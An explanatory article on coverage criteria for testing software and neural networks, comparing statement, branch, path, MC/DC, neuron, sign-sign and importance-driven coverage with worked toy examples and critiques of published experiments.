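# Coverage criteria that count only the causally important parts of a neural network

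## Test coverage and what it means for a neuron to matter

A test suite is a set of inputs used to test a system, and test coverage measures how much of the system those inputs have exercised. Programmers have used coverage since the 1960s to find the parts of a program that no test has reached, and safety standards for aircraft and cars require it. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists the things a test suite should exercise, called coverage units, and gives the share exercised so far.

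Test coverage for an ordinary program measures which pieces of code the tests run. This doesn't carry over to a neural network, because much the same code runs for every input and only the numbers differ. Researchers therefore chose other units, most often neurons, the small computing elements that make up a network's layers. They usually count a neuron as exercised once some test makes it active, but a neuron can be active without affecting the output. A smaller group of criteria are meant to count a neuron, a connection or a larger internal pattern only when it contributes to the result. These criteria use different definitions of "contributes", which give different answers even for a network with four neurons.

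### Statements, branches and paths

The program below divides six sweets equally among the children present. There are two children, and `a` and `b` record whether each one came.

```
count = 0
if a: count = count + 1
if b: count = count + 1
return 6 / count
```

It has a fault: if neither child came, it divides by zero.

Statement coverage is the fraction of statements that at least one test runs. A single test with both children present runs every statement, so coverage is 100%, and the code returns the correct answer of three sweets each. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) calls statement coverage the weakest criterion in wide use. When an `if` has no `else`, as here, a test can run every statement without checking what happens when the condition is false.

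Branch coverage instead counts the outcomes of each decision. The program has four outcomes (`a` true, `a` false, `b` true, `b` false), and the test with both children present covers two of them. A pair of tests, one with only the first child and one with only the second, covers all four. Any suite with full branch coverage also has full statement coverage, so branch coverage "subsumes" statement coverage, in the terminology of *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997). The pair of tests still misses the fault, because neither test makes both conditions false at once.

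A path is a route through a program from start to end, and path coverage is the share of paths that the tests follow. The example program has four paths, one for each combination of `a` and `b`. Only path coverage requires a test of the empty room.

| Test suite | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Path coverage | Finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both children | 100% | 50% | 25% | No |
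| First child alone; second child alone | 100% | 100% | 50% | No |
| All four combinations | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The difficulty with path coverage is the number of paths. Every further `if` in the sequence doubles it, so N of them give 2^N paths: four in the program above, about a million for twenty decisions, over a billion for thirty. Loops are worse, since each number of repetitions makes a new path and the total has no limit. Gay (2016), in *Path Coverage*, a set of lecture slides, takes a small loop and caps it at 20 rounds. Full path coverage would still need 3,656,158,440,062,976 tests, which at a thousand tests a second would take 116,000 years. (The number is 6^20, which is what a loop with six ways through its body gives after 20 rounds.)

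Some of the paths on the list can never run at all. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) has an example of this kind, which forces a number into the range from 0 to 10:

```
if x < 0:  x = 0
if x > 10: x = 10
```

Only three of the four paths can run, so path coverage can't exceed three out of four. A negative `x` becomes 0 on the first line, and 0 is not greater than 10, so no input makes both conditions true. This is easy to see in two adjacent lines, but the same dependence can hold between decisions hundreds of lines apart, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether a given piece of code is reachable. Coverage tools generally don't check reachability. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) describes a case in which JaCoCo, a coverage tool for Java, marked a line as only partly covered although the missing branch could not occur on the path under study. A tester who sees a gap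 in coverage therefore doesn't know whether a test is missing or whether no test could fill the gap.

Engineers can deal with this by setting a target below 100%, or by having somebody justify every unit left uncovered, which takes a lot of reading. They can also sort the paths into a finite number of classes and require one test from each, for instance by treating two runs as equivalent when they differ only in how many times they repeat the same route through a loop. Any such grouping requires someone to judge which differences between runs are worth testing.

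Coverage has a further weakness, which matters most for neural networks, in that a statement can run without affecting the result. *Structural Testing* gives the example of a function that decodes text from web addresses and turns two hexadecimal digits into a character by computing 16 times the first digit plus the second. Suppose the programmer typed 6 instead of 16. Every test whose first digit is 0 runs the faulty line and still gets the right answer, so the line counts as covered even though the error had no effect. Aviation standards partly address this with MC/DC, a criterion that requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own.

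### Counting active neurons

A neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, were the first to define coverage on these activations. They had noticed that ordinary code coverage was useless for networks: in most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code, while it activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Their neuron coverage is the number of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, divided by the number of all neurons. A neuron needs to pass the threshold on one test only, as *RobOT* (2021) spells out. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has the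 symbol for "on every test", evidently a slip, since the surrounding text describes a running count of neurons activated so far.)

Pei and colleagues argue for neuron coverage by analogy with a classifier that sorts images into cars and faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red. If the network mistook a red nose for a car, ordinary photographs would rarely reveal the error, because few of them show clowns. The researchers' program therefore searches for unusual inputs. It starts from an ordinary image and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a neuron that no test has yet activated and to make several similar networks disagree about the image. The inputs it found had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones.

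A single threshold is crude, since it treats an activation just above the line and one a hundred times larger as the same event. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced it with ranges. They record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training data, divide the interval into k equal sections, and count a section as covered when some test puts the neuron's activation inside it. The k-multisection neuron coverage of the network is then

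```
        sections covered, added up over all neurons
        -------------------------------------------
                  k × number of neurons
```

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5. Tests that give it values of 1, 1.5 and 9 cover two of its five sections. Ma and colleagues call the values outside the training range the corner-case region and have separate criteria for it. A test that keeps every neuron within its training range covers exactly one section of each, so the first such test brings coverage to 1/k, whatever the input is.

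Both measures count a neuron's activity regardless of its effect. Pei and colleagues recognised this problem and assumed that a neuron's influence on later neurons falls with its output and disappears at zero. This assumption ignores the weights, since a neuron with a large activation but negligible outgoing weights has almost no influence. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, object that both criteria count activations "irrespective of the added value of a neuron to the final decision", and add that a neuron may be working in favour of a class other than the correct one. Most of the field still relies on activations. In a survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, 73.4% of the criteria use some internal information but neither weights nor gradients, and only 13.9% use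 all internal information. Guo, Tao and colleagues also note growing doubt, from about 2021, over whether the established criteria are reliable.

### Four ways to score a neuron

Counting only the neurons that matter requires a way to score each neuron's importance. Four scores are in common use. The easiest to compute is the neuron's activation, which requires only running the network. Whether activation is a good measure of importance depends on whether the assumption that Pei and colleagues made is correct.

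Another measure is gradient times activation. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the activation estimates the neuron's contribution to the output, meaning how far the output would fall if the activation went to zero. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation goes from its current value to zero. One backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the estimate for every neuron.

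Relevance is the score from layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the value that the network gives to its chosen answer and hands this value back through the layers, with each neuron dividing what it received among the neurons that fed it. The rule that Gerasimou and colleagues use for a fully connected layer is

```
R(j) = Σ_k  [ x(j)·w(j,k) / ( Σ_i x(i)·w(i,k) + ε ) ] · R(k)
```

Here x(j) is the activation of neuron j, w(j,k) is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and R(k) is the relevance already assigned to neuron k. The product x(j)·w(j,k) is what j contributed to k, and the fraction is its share of all the contributions to k. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1. Their shares are three quarters and one quarter, so it passes back 6 and 2, which add up to 8. The rule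 preserves total relevance in every layer in the same way, apart from the effects of ε and the treatment of biases.

The division of credit can stop being sensible when contributions have opposite signs. If the contributions are 3 and -2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the same neuron passes back 240 and -232. These still total 8, but each is far larger than the amount being divided.

Gerasimou and colleagues prefer relevance to gradients because a gradient gives the direction in which the output is most sensitive, whereas relevance divides up the output that the network produced. This distinction matters less in networks whose functions are all piecewise linear, as ReLU is. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that relevance in these networks reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input. Relevance and gradient times activation are therefore nearly the same score there, and they have the same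 blind spot.

Ablation is the most direct of the four methods. The tester sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, then reruns the rest of the network to see whether the output changes. This tests the neuron's effect by experiment, while the other methods only estimate it. Ablation takes a lot of computation because each neuron needs a separate run, and the largest network in the *DeepXplore* study has 94,059 neurons.

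### A network small enough to check by hand

The four scores come apart on a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1:

```
h1 = a      h2 = b      h3 = c
s  = ReLU(1 - 2·h1 - 2·h2)
y  = 1 - s + 0·h3
```

If a and b are both 0, s is 1 and the output y is 0. If either is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is negative, so s is 0 and y is 1. The network therefore computes "a or b". The neuron h3 copies c, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it can never affect the output.

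On the input (1,1,1), the neurons h1, h2 and h3 are all active. Setting h1 to zero raises the sum inside the ReLU from -3 to -1, so s stays at 0 and y stays at 1. Removing only h2 or only h3 also leaves s and y unchanged. But removing h1 and h2 together raises s to 1, and y falls from 1 to 0. The two neurons are redundant, since either one is enough to keep y at 1. Any test that removes one neuron at a time will miss this and give h1 and h2 the same score as h3, which has no effect on the output.

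On (1,0,0), h1 has no backup. Removing it turns y from 1 to 0, so h1 matters, yet its gradient is zero. As h1 rises from 0, y climbs until h1 reaches one half and then stays at 1, so a small change around h1 = 1 has no effect. This is called saturation, and a score that looks only at small changes misses h1's effect on the output. Gradient times activation is also zero, and the relevance rule above passes back nothing because s is 0 and h3 has no weight.

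The table shows which of the four inner neurons each score would count as covered, if covered means a score other than zero.

| Score | Covered on (1,1,1) | Covered on (1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | h1, h2, h3 | h1 |
| Gradient times activation | none | none |
| Relevance, biases ignored | none | none |
| Relevance, biases shared equally | h1, h2, h3, s | h1, h2, h3, s |
| Ablation to zero, one at a time | none | h1 |
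| Ablation to the average, one at a time | s | s |

Relevance takes up two rows because of the constants. On both inputs, the whole output of 1 comes from the constant term in y and can't be attributed to any neuron. In a footnote, Gerasimou and colleagues say they redistribute a bias's share of relevance over the layer's inputs. If that share is split equally, then on (1,1,1) h1 and h2 receive 0.25 each and h3 receives 0.5. So h3 gets more relevance than h1 or h2, even though it is the only one of the three that can't influence the output. Real networks have many more inputs per neuron, which should dilute the effect, but an implementation detail can still determine what counts as covered.

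Ablation also requires choosing a replacement value. If a and b are each 1 half the time, independently, the average of h1 is 0.5 and the average of s is 0.25. On (1,0,0), setting h1 to 0.5 brings the sum inside the ReLU to exactly zero, and y doesn't change. Setting s to 0.25 lowers y to 0.75. Replacing with zero therefore picks out only h1, and replacing with the average picks out only s. Both results are valid, because the first method measures the effect of removing a neuron and the second measures the effect of holding it at its average value. The second result also shows that a silent neuron can influence the output, since s being silent is what keeps y at 1 here.

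*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, a fairly good remedy for saturation. DeepLIFT compares the input with a chosen reference input and divides the whole difference in output among the neurons, so neurons can get credit even where the gradient is zero. If the reference is (0,0,0) and each change is divided in proportion to what every input contributed to it, h1 gets the full credit of 1 on (1,0,0). On (1,1,1), h1 and h2 get 0.5 each and h3 gets nothing, which is about what one would want. The scores depend on the reference, however. If the reference is (0,1,0), for which y is already 1, there is no difference to explain and every neuron scores zero. The paper lists the choice of a good reference as an open question. Gerasimou and colleagues name DeepLIFT as a possible substitute for relevance in their criterion.

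Redundancy is harder to handle with ablation because one has to remove neurons in groups. The 94,059 neurons of that largest network form about 4.4 billion pairs, and a redundant group may contain more than two neurons.

Even so, an imperfect score can be more useful to a tester than activity alone. Suppose faulty training had left the network without its connection from h2, so that s = ReLU(1 - 2·h1). The output is now wrong whenever b is 1 and a is 0. Together, the tests (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) activate all four neurons and, with k = 2, cover every section of every neuron. Both outputs are correct, so the tests miss the fault even though coverage is complete by either measure. Under ablation to zero, the same tests cover only h1 and s. A tester who then looks for an input on which h2 matters will soon try (0,1,0) and find that the network outputs 0 instead of 1.

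The tester will look for an input on which h3 also matters, but none exists. Like the path that no input can follow, h3 would keep coverage from ever rising above three quarters, even for the correct network. With only four neurons, the tester can find the zero weight by inspection. In a large network, a neuron that has never counted toward coverage may be useless, may have had a backup on every test so far, or may matter only on inputs that haven't been tried.

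## Sign-sign coverage, which requires one neuron to change another

Long before anyone tested neural networks, software engineers had criteria that require a piece of code to affect something as well as run. One of these, MC/DC, became the model for a network criterion in 2018. Two later refinements of the idea help us judge how well it carried over to neural networks.

### Effects in ordinary programs

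MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. A decision is an expression that comes out true or false, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts it contains. In this line from a fire alarm, `smoke` and `heat` are the conditions:

```
alarm = smoke or heat
```

A test with both smoke and heat and a test with neither produce both outcomes, so together they satisfy branch coverage. But both would still pass if the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`. MC/DC also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision on its own. For `smoke`, this means two tests without heat, one with smoke and one without, and for `heat`, two tests without smoke, one with heat and one without. Three tests are enough for both conditions, and the one with smoke alone exposes the mistaken `and`. This strict version needs at least N+1 tests for a decision with N conditions,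 while testing every combination takes 2^N. A looser version, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change too, provided they can't affect the outcome. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives certifiers a five-step method for checking MC/DC claims about level A aviation software, the most critical class.

MC/DC covers only the decision, so a test suite can satisfy it without checking what the decision led to. Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, therefore start from the checks in a test suite, such as a line that compares a result with 5. They trace backwards through a recorded run to find every statement that helped produce the checked value. Checked coverage is the share of statements found this way. In their example, a function returns the larger of two numbers and also adds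 one to a counter of calls. The test checks only the returned number, so the statement that updates the counter runs but doesn't add to checked coverage.

Checked coverage can be much lower than statement coverage. One test in Jaxen, a Java library, ran 83% of a parser's statements but checked none of the results, so its checked coverage was 0%. Adding a check that the parser returned something raised the figure to 65%. Across seven open-source projects, statement coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage 43%, though part of the gap came from code that the tracing tool couldn't follow. The rise to 65% also shows a weakness of checked coverage, since the parser could return a wrong result and still pass the test. Checked coverage would also accept the 6 typed for 16 in the web-address example, because the product flows into the result even when the first digit is 0.

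A backward trace picks up every value that went into a result, including values that made no difference to it. Whalen, Gay and colleagues, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013), deal with this by requiring the effect of a condition to reach an output. Their example, renamed to fit the fire alarm, has two lines:

```
fire  = smoke or heat
alarm = fire and power
```

Four tests satisfy MC/DC on both lines: smoke alone, heat alone, power alone, and all three together. Suppose again that the programmer typed `and` for `or`. `fire` is now wrong in the first two tests, but the power is off in both, so `alarm` is false either way and every test passes. The tests still satisfy MC/DC because smoke and heat change `fire`.

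Whalen and colleagues call an expression observable on a test if changing its value, and nothing else in the program, changes the output. This is the same idea as ablation. Observable MC/DC requires two tests for every condition, one where forcing the condition to true changes the output and one where forcing it to false does. Running a modified program for each condition takes too long, so in practice they attach a tag to each condition and track which tags reach the output. This method sometimes overcounts, because if both branches of an `if` set the output to 0, the condition's tag still reaches the output even though the condition has no effect on it.

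Observable MC/DC was tested on four avionics systems and a microwave oven controller, with up to 250 planted faults in each. When the programs consisted of many short statements and the tests checked only outputs, suites built for MC/DC found 3% to 77% of the faults, while suites built for observable MC/DC found 91% to 98%. In the most extreme case the observable MC/DC suite was also much larger, with 236 tests against 26, but size doesn't explain the whole result. On the lateral flight controls, 47 observable MC/DC tests found 95% of the faults, while 51 MC/DC tests found 55%. The drawback of observable MC/DC is that more of its requirements are impossible to meet. In one version of a cockpit display system, the share of requirements that any test could satisfy fell from 98.1% to 68.7%.

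### The sign-sign condition

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. They replaced true and false with the sign of the sum that enters a neuron's ReLU, counting zero as positive.

A coverage unit is a pair of neurons, i in layer k and j in layer k+1. Two test inputs x1 and x2 cover the pair if

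```
sign(i, x1) ≠ sign(i, x2)
sign(l, x1) = sign(l, x2)   for every other neuron l in layer k
sign(j, x1) ≠ sign(j, x2)
```

Sign-sign coverage is the fraction of pairs that are covered. A neuron that changes sign is active on one of the two inputs, so full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, except when a sum is exactly zero.

The number of units grows with the product of the layer sizes. A layer of 120 neurons followed by one of 84 has 204 units under neuron coverage and 120 × 84 = 10,080 under sign-sign coverage. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten connections with the largest weights into each neuron, which would leave 840 units. On their small networks, this changed the results by only a few percentage points.

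A neuron can also have a large effect without any change of sign, so three variants replace one or both of the sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value.

| Criterion | Neuron i | Others in its layer | Neuron j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes value, keeps sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps sign |
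| Value-value | changes value, keeps sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps sign |

The tester decides what counts as a sufficient change. Sun and colleagues required neuron j's value to grow at least twofold in the sign-value experiments and fivefold in the value-value ones. They set no requirement for neuron i, to save time. This removes much of the purpose of the value-sign and value-value variants, because two inputs that cover one connection into j then cover all the others. The 100% value-sign coverage they report on nine of their ten small networks is therefore easier to reach than the definition suggests.

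### Finding pairs of inputs

Two ordinary images will rarely agree on the sign of every neuron in a layer except one, so a tester has to construct the second input. Sun and colleagues do this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. This works because a ReLU network becomes linear once the sign of every neuron is fixed. They run the network on x1, record the signs, and use them to set the constraints for x2. Every neuron before layer k and every neuron in layer k except i must keep its sign, while i and j must change theirs. Among the images that meet these constraints, the solver picks the one whose largest pixel change from x1 is smallest. In the networks they timed, each call to the solver took less than a second on a laptop.

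If the solver finds nothing, no suitable x2 exists with the same signs in the earlier layers, but another starting image might still work. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, choose the starting image more carefully. Concolic testing, a technique from software testing, alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving symbolic constraints to find the next input. For sign-sign coverage, their tool runs the existing tests and picks the one where the sum entering neuron i is closest to zero, and so easiest to push past zero. It passes that test to the solver, adds the resulting image to the suite and repeats. Sun, Wu and colleagues also show that deciding whether any test suite can meet a requirement of this general kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

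For larger networks, Sun, Huang and colleagues replaced the solver with a gradient-based search. It can handle millions of neurons but may fail to find a pair even when one exists.

### The original experiments

The main experiments used ten small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each with three to five hidden layers of fewer than 100 neurons. Sign-sign coverage reached between 86.7% and 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two nearly identical images to which the network gives different labels. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the version Sun, Huang and colleagues published in 2019, adds that on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, coverage exceeded 90%, and 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial. VGG16, a much larger photograph classifier, had too many neuron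 pairs to test, so they sampled 2,000 in which an arbitrary group of neurons took the place of neuron i. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of those tests were adversarial.

These rates depend heavily on how the search works, and the solver is designed to look for the nearest image. With the concolic tool on MNIST, only 0.02% of the sign-sign tests were adversarial, compared with 13.93% of the tests generated for plain neuron coverage. The set-ups differed, however. The neuron-coverage runs started from one image, while the sign-sign runs started from 1,000 and covered only some of the neurons. Still, the stricter criterion did not reliably lead to more adversarial examples.

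In the 2019 version, Sun and colleagues also tested whether coverage rises with the variety of the tests. They measured coverage on MNIST images of the digit 0 only, then on 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with the zeros alone, and so did the multisection version with two sections. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose roughly in a straight line as they added digits, and even the full set of 10,000 images left most pairs uncovered. They take this as evidence that sign-sign coverage measures how many tests are meaningfully different. But each new digit also added about 1,000 images, and the criterion compares images two at a time, so the number of possible comparisons grew from about half a million to about 50 million. Some of the rise would probably have occurred without any new digits. A fairer test would have kept the number of images constant.

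### Whether a covered pair shows cause and effect

Sun and colleagues describe their criteria as the first to "capture and quantify the causal relationships" in a network. Between neighbouring layers, this claim would be well supported if neurons could only be 0 or 1, because a neuron that kept its state would also keep its value, and the condition would amount to MC/DC. But ReLU neurons can keep their sign while their value changes a great deal, and the criterion ignores such changes in the rest of the layer.

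In the paper's worked example of the problem, three neurons feed neuron j with weights 2, -7 and 1, and neuron j has no bias.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Sum entering j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on x1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Activations on x2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | -14 |

Only the first neuron in the layer changes sign, because the sum entering the second goes from 0 to 2 and zero counts as positive. Under the criterion, the first neuron therefore counts as changing j. But switching off the first neuron alone lowers the sum entering j from 0.8 to 0, which is still positive by the paper's definition. The second neuron's rise lowers that sum by 14, which is enough on its own to change the sign of j. A pair can count as covered even when the weight between its two neurons is zero, as long as the value of another neuron in the layer changes enough.

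*Causal program dependence analysis* (Lee, Binkley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes associations, meaning things that happen together, from interventions, which change one thing to see what results. It uses interventions to measure how strongly one part of a program depends on another. A sign-sign pair changes the input, which changes activations throughout the layer, so it shows something closer to an association between the two neurons. An intervention would be easy to add by keeping x1, replacing only the activation of i with its value on x2, and recomputing j. In the example, that one subtraction shows that the criterion wrongly credits i with the change in j.

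Even a real effect on j may not reach the network's decision, because j may have negligible outgoing weights or later layers may cancel the change, just as the missing power hid the error in `fire`. Sun and colleagues chose neighbouring layers to get a finer view than inputs and outputs alone provide, but their criteria have no equivalent of the requirement that Whalen and colleagues added to MC/DC. A network version of that requirement would have to change j alone and check whether the label, or at least the score behind it, also changes.

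The condition can also be impossible to meet. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, they always change sign together, so neither can change alone. In the layer of 120 neurons, one such duplicate would make 168 of the 10,080 pairs uncoverable, although both neurons may matter to the output. Neurons that are similar but not identical presumably make other pairs very hard to cover. Sun and colleagues found that deeper layers tended to be harder to cover, and their lowest coverage, 86.7%, came from a network with five hidden layers. Whalen and colleagues used a verification tool that could prove which of their requirements were impossible. Sun and colleagues' solver can't prove this for the network as a whole, so a tester can't tell how many of the missing 13.3% of pairs were possible to cover.

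## Importance-Driven Coverage (DeepImportance)

Unlike sign-sign coverage, which is limited to neighbouring layers, Gerasimou and colleagues' tool DeepImportance starts from the network's output. It uses relevance to find the few neurons in one layer that contribute most to that output, then measures how many combinations of those neurons' activity a test suite produces. This measure is called Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC).

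### From relevance to combinations

The tester picks a number m and a layer, normally the last one before the output. DeepImportance computes each neuron's relevance on every training image, adds up the results for each neuron, and keeps the layer's m neurons with the highest totals.

The next step divides each important neuron's activity into a few typical levels. DeepImportance records the neuron's activation on every training image and groups the values with k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres so that values lie close to their nearest centre. To choose k, it tries several numbers and compares the results by their silhouette score. For one activation, let A be the average distance to the other activations in its cluster, and B the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

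```
(B - A) / max(A, B)
```

which is close to 1 when the activation sits well inside its own cluster. The silhouette score is the average over all activations. Take the values 0, 1, 9 and 10. Splitting them into {0, 1} and {9, 10} gives 0.89, while {0, 1}, {9} and {10} gives only 0.44, because a value alone in its cluster scores zero. DeepImportance would keep two clusters.

In the experiments, each neuron had two to four clusters. The silhouette score compares clusters with one another, so it requires at least two, and the tool therefore splits even a neuron whose activations form a single group. Gerasimou and colleagues argue that their clusters correspond to meaningful differences between inputs, unlike the equal sections that Ma and colleagues use, but they leave a proper check of the clusters to future work.

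A coverage unit is a combination of clusters, one from each important neuron. If the neurons have c1, c2, ..., cm clusters, then

```
        combinations that at least one test reaches
IDC  =  -------------------------------------------
                  c1 × c2 × ... × cm
```

A test reaches the combination of clusters whose centres are nearest to the activations it produces. Suppose m is 3 and neurons p, q and r each have a low and a high cluster, centred on 0 and 4 for p, 1 and 6 for q, and 0 and 2 for r. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

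| Test | Activation of p | Activation of q | Activation of r | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.1 | low, high, low |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | high, low, high |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 | low, high, low |
| 4 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.2 | high, high, low |

Test 3 repeats the combination from test 1, so the four tests cover three of the eight combinations, or 37.5%. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would have reached 100% after test 2.

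Every test falls into exactly one combination, even if its activations are unusual. A test that gave p an activation of 400 would still count as "high" for p, just like test 4.

### Why m has to stay small

The number of combinations grows exponentially, like the number of paths through a program. The last layer before the output in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, has 84 neurons. With two clusters per neuron, there are 2^84, or about 1.9 × 10^25, combinations. At a thousand tests a second, covering them all would take about 600 trillion years, even if every test reached a new one.

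Gerasimou and colleagues therefore set m to 6, 8, 10 or 12. Their networks had 64 to 486 combinations at m = 6 and 4,096 to 69,984 at m = 12. The 10,000 test images of MNIST can cover at most 14% of 69,984 combinations. On LeNet-4, coverage of one enlarged test set fell from 65.8% at m = 6 to 18.1% at m = 10. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the tester also reports m and the number of clusters.

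Gerasimou and colleagues present m as a way to match the depth of testing to the budget, with larger values for safety-critical systems. They leave choosing m automatically to future work. But when m is small, IDC ignores most of the layer, such as 78 of the 84 neurons in that layer of LeNet-5 when m = 6.

Another way to limit the count is to require only combinations of two neurons. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes DeepCT, a 2019 criterion that borrows this idea from combinatorial testing. The 84 neurons form 3,486 pairs, so two clusters per neuron would give 13,944 units, few enough to include every neuron in the layer. But such a criterion can't register a fault that depends on three or more neurons together.

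### Do the chosen neurons matter?

Gerasimou and colleagues tested five networks, all small for 2020. Three were versions of LeNet with 7,206 to 107,786 parameters and over 98% accuracy on MNIST. A 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 had about 950,000 parameters and labelled 77.68% of its test images correctly. The largest, Nvidia's Dave-2, had 2.1 million parameters and predicted a steering angle from images taken through a car's windscreen. Two years earlier, Sun and colleagues had tried sign-sign coverage on VGG16, which has over 100 million parameters.

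The DeepImportance paper tests whether relevance identifies important neurons by perturbing the most relevant pixels of each test image, up to a tenth of the total, and measuring how far the activations of the chosen neurons move. On LeNet-5, the average distance was 4.18, compared with 0.93 for the same number of random neurons. Across the five networks, the activations of the chosen neurons moved 2.4 to 4.5 times as far as those of the random ones.

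This is fairly weak evidence. Relevance reaches a pixel through the neurons above it, so the most relevant pixels tend to feed the most relevant neurons. Changing those pixels would therefore change those neurons' activations more, almost by construction. Relevance also grows with activation, so the chosen neurons probably have larger activations at the start and more room to change. Most importantly, the experiment measures how much the neurons' activations change, not whether the output depends on these neurons.

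Ablation would be a more direct test. One could remove the six chosen neurons and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing six random neurons. Using the six most active neurons as the baseline would be a stricter test, since it would show whether relevance provides any information beyond activation.

On the project's website, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues describe a further experiment that does involve the output. They retrained networks on inputs produced to raise IDC and found that the networks became more robust to images whose important parts were missing. Retraining on randomly perturbed images didn't help. This suggests that the IDC inputs have some use. However, if relevance also determined which parts of an image counted as important, as it did in the other experiments, the networks had been trained on images much like those used to test them.

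### Coverage with altered images

The main experiment compares two ways of enlarging a test set. Gerasimou and colleagues copied each test image and added noise to its most relevant pixels (the top 2%, or 15 pixels on MNIST). They made a second set of copies with noise in the same number of random pixels. The table gives IDC at m = 6, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Test images alone | With copies, random pixels perturbed | With copies, relevant pixels perturbed |
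|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

Most of the increase comes from having more images. On LeNet-4, random perturbations account for 5.4 of the 7.0 points. The remaining 1.6 points are equivalent to one combination if there are 64, or about eight if there are 486, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.7 points. Still, perturbing relevant pixels gave higher coverage than perturbing random ones on all five networks and at every value of m, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the older criteria gave random perturbations the higher score on every network except LeNet-1.

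Gerasimou and colleagues conclude that IDC helps testers build a set of meaningfully different inputs. The result is consistent with this, but it has the same weakness as the check on importance. They used relevance to choose both the pixels to perturb and the neurons to watch, so IDC was likely to respond more to changes in those pixels whether or not the images differed meaningfully.

The researchers also added adversarial examples from four standard attacks. On LeNet-5, this raised IDC from 47.0% to between 49.8% and 51.6%, while adding images with ordinary noise raised it to 48.1%. They take the difference as a sign that IDC can detect faults. However, in the previous experiment, noise in random pixels raised IDC on the same network to 51.1%, more than two of the four attacks did. The gap between noise and attacks therefore seems to depend on the kind of noise.

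Some criteria based only on activation reacted much more strongly than IDC. Ma and colleagues proposed one that measures the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above their highest activation in training. On LeNet-5, two of the attacks raised it from 13.8% to 71.3% and 83.2%, while IDC reached only 51.6% with each. This is expected because IDC assigns an extreme activation to the nearest ordinary cluster. But the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes very subtle changes, left the older measure at 13.8% and raised IDC to 49.8%.

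IDC goes up whenever an image reaches a new combination, even if nothing like that image could occur in use. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) filter out unrealistic inputs before measuring coverage. They then train a separate network to compress images into a few numbers, which may correspond to an object's size or position, and count combinations of those numbers. Their criterion doesn't use the tested network's internals. It is also abbreviated to IDC, and Guo and colleagues use the abbreviation for both criteria in their survey.

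The score also depends on the layer. With four important neurons per layer, the LeNet-4 test images covered 33.9% of combinations in the first convolutional layer, 81.6% in the second and 86.0% in the last layer before the output. Gerasimou and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers extracting more meaningful information. A simpler explanation could be that the deeper layers have fewer clusters per neuron and so fewer combinations to cover. Four neurons form 16 combinations with two clusters each and 81 with three. The paper doesn't give the number of clusters for each layer.

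### Rare cases and impossible combinations

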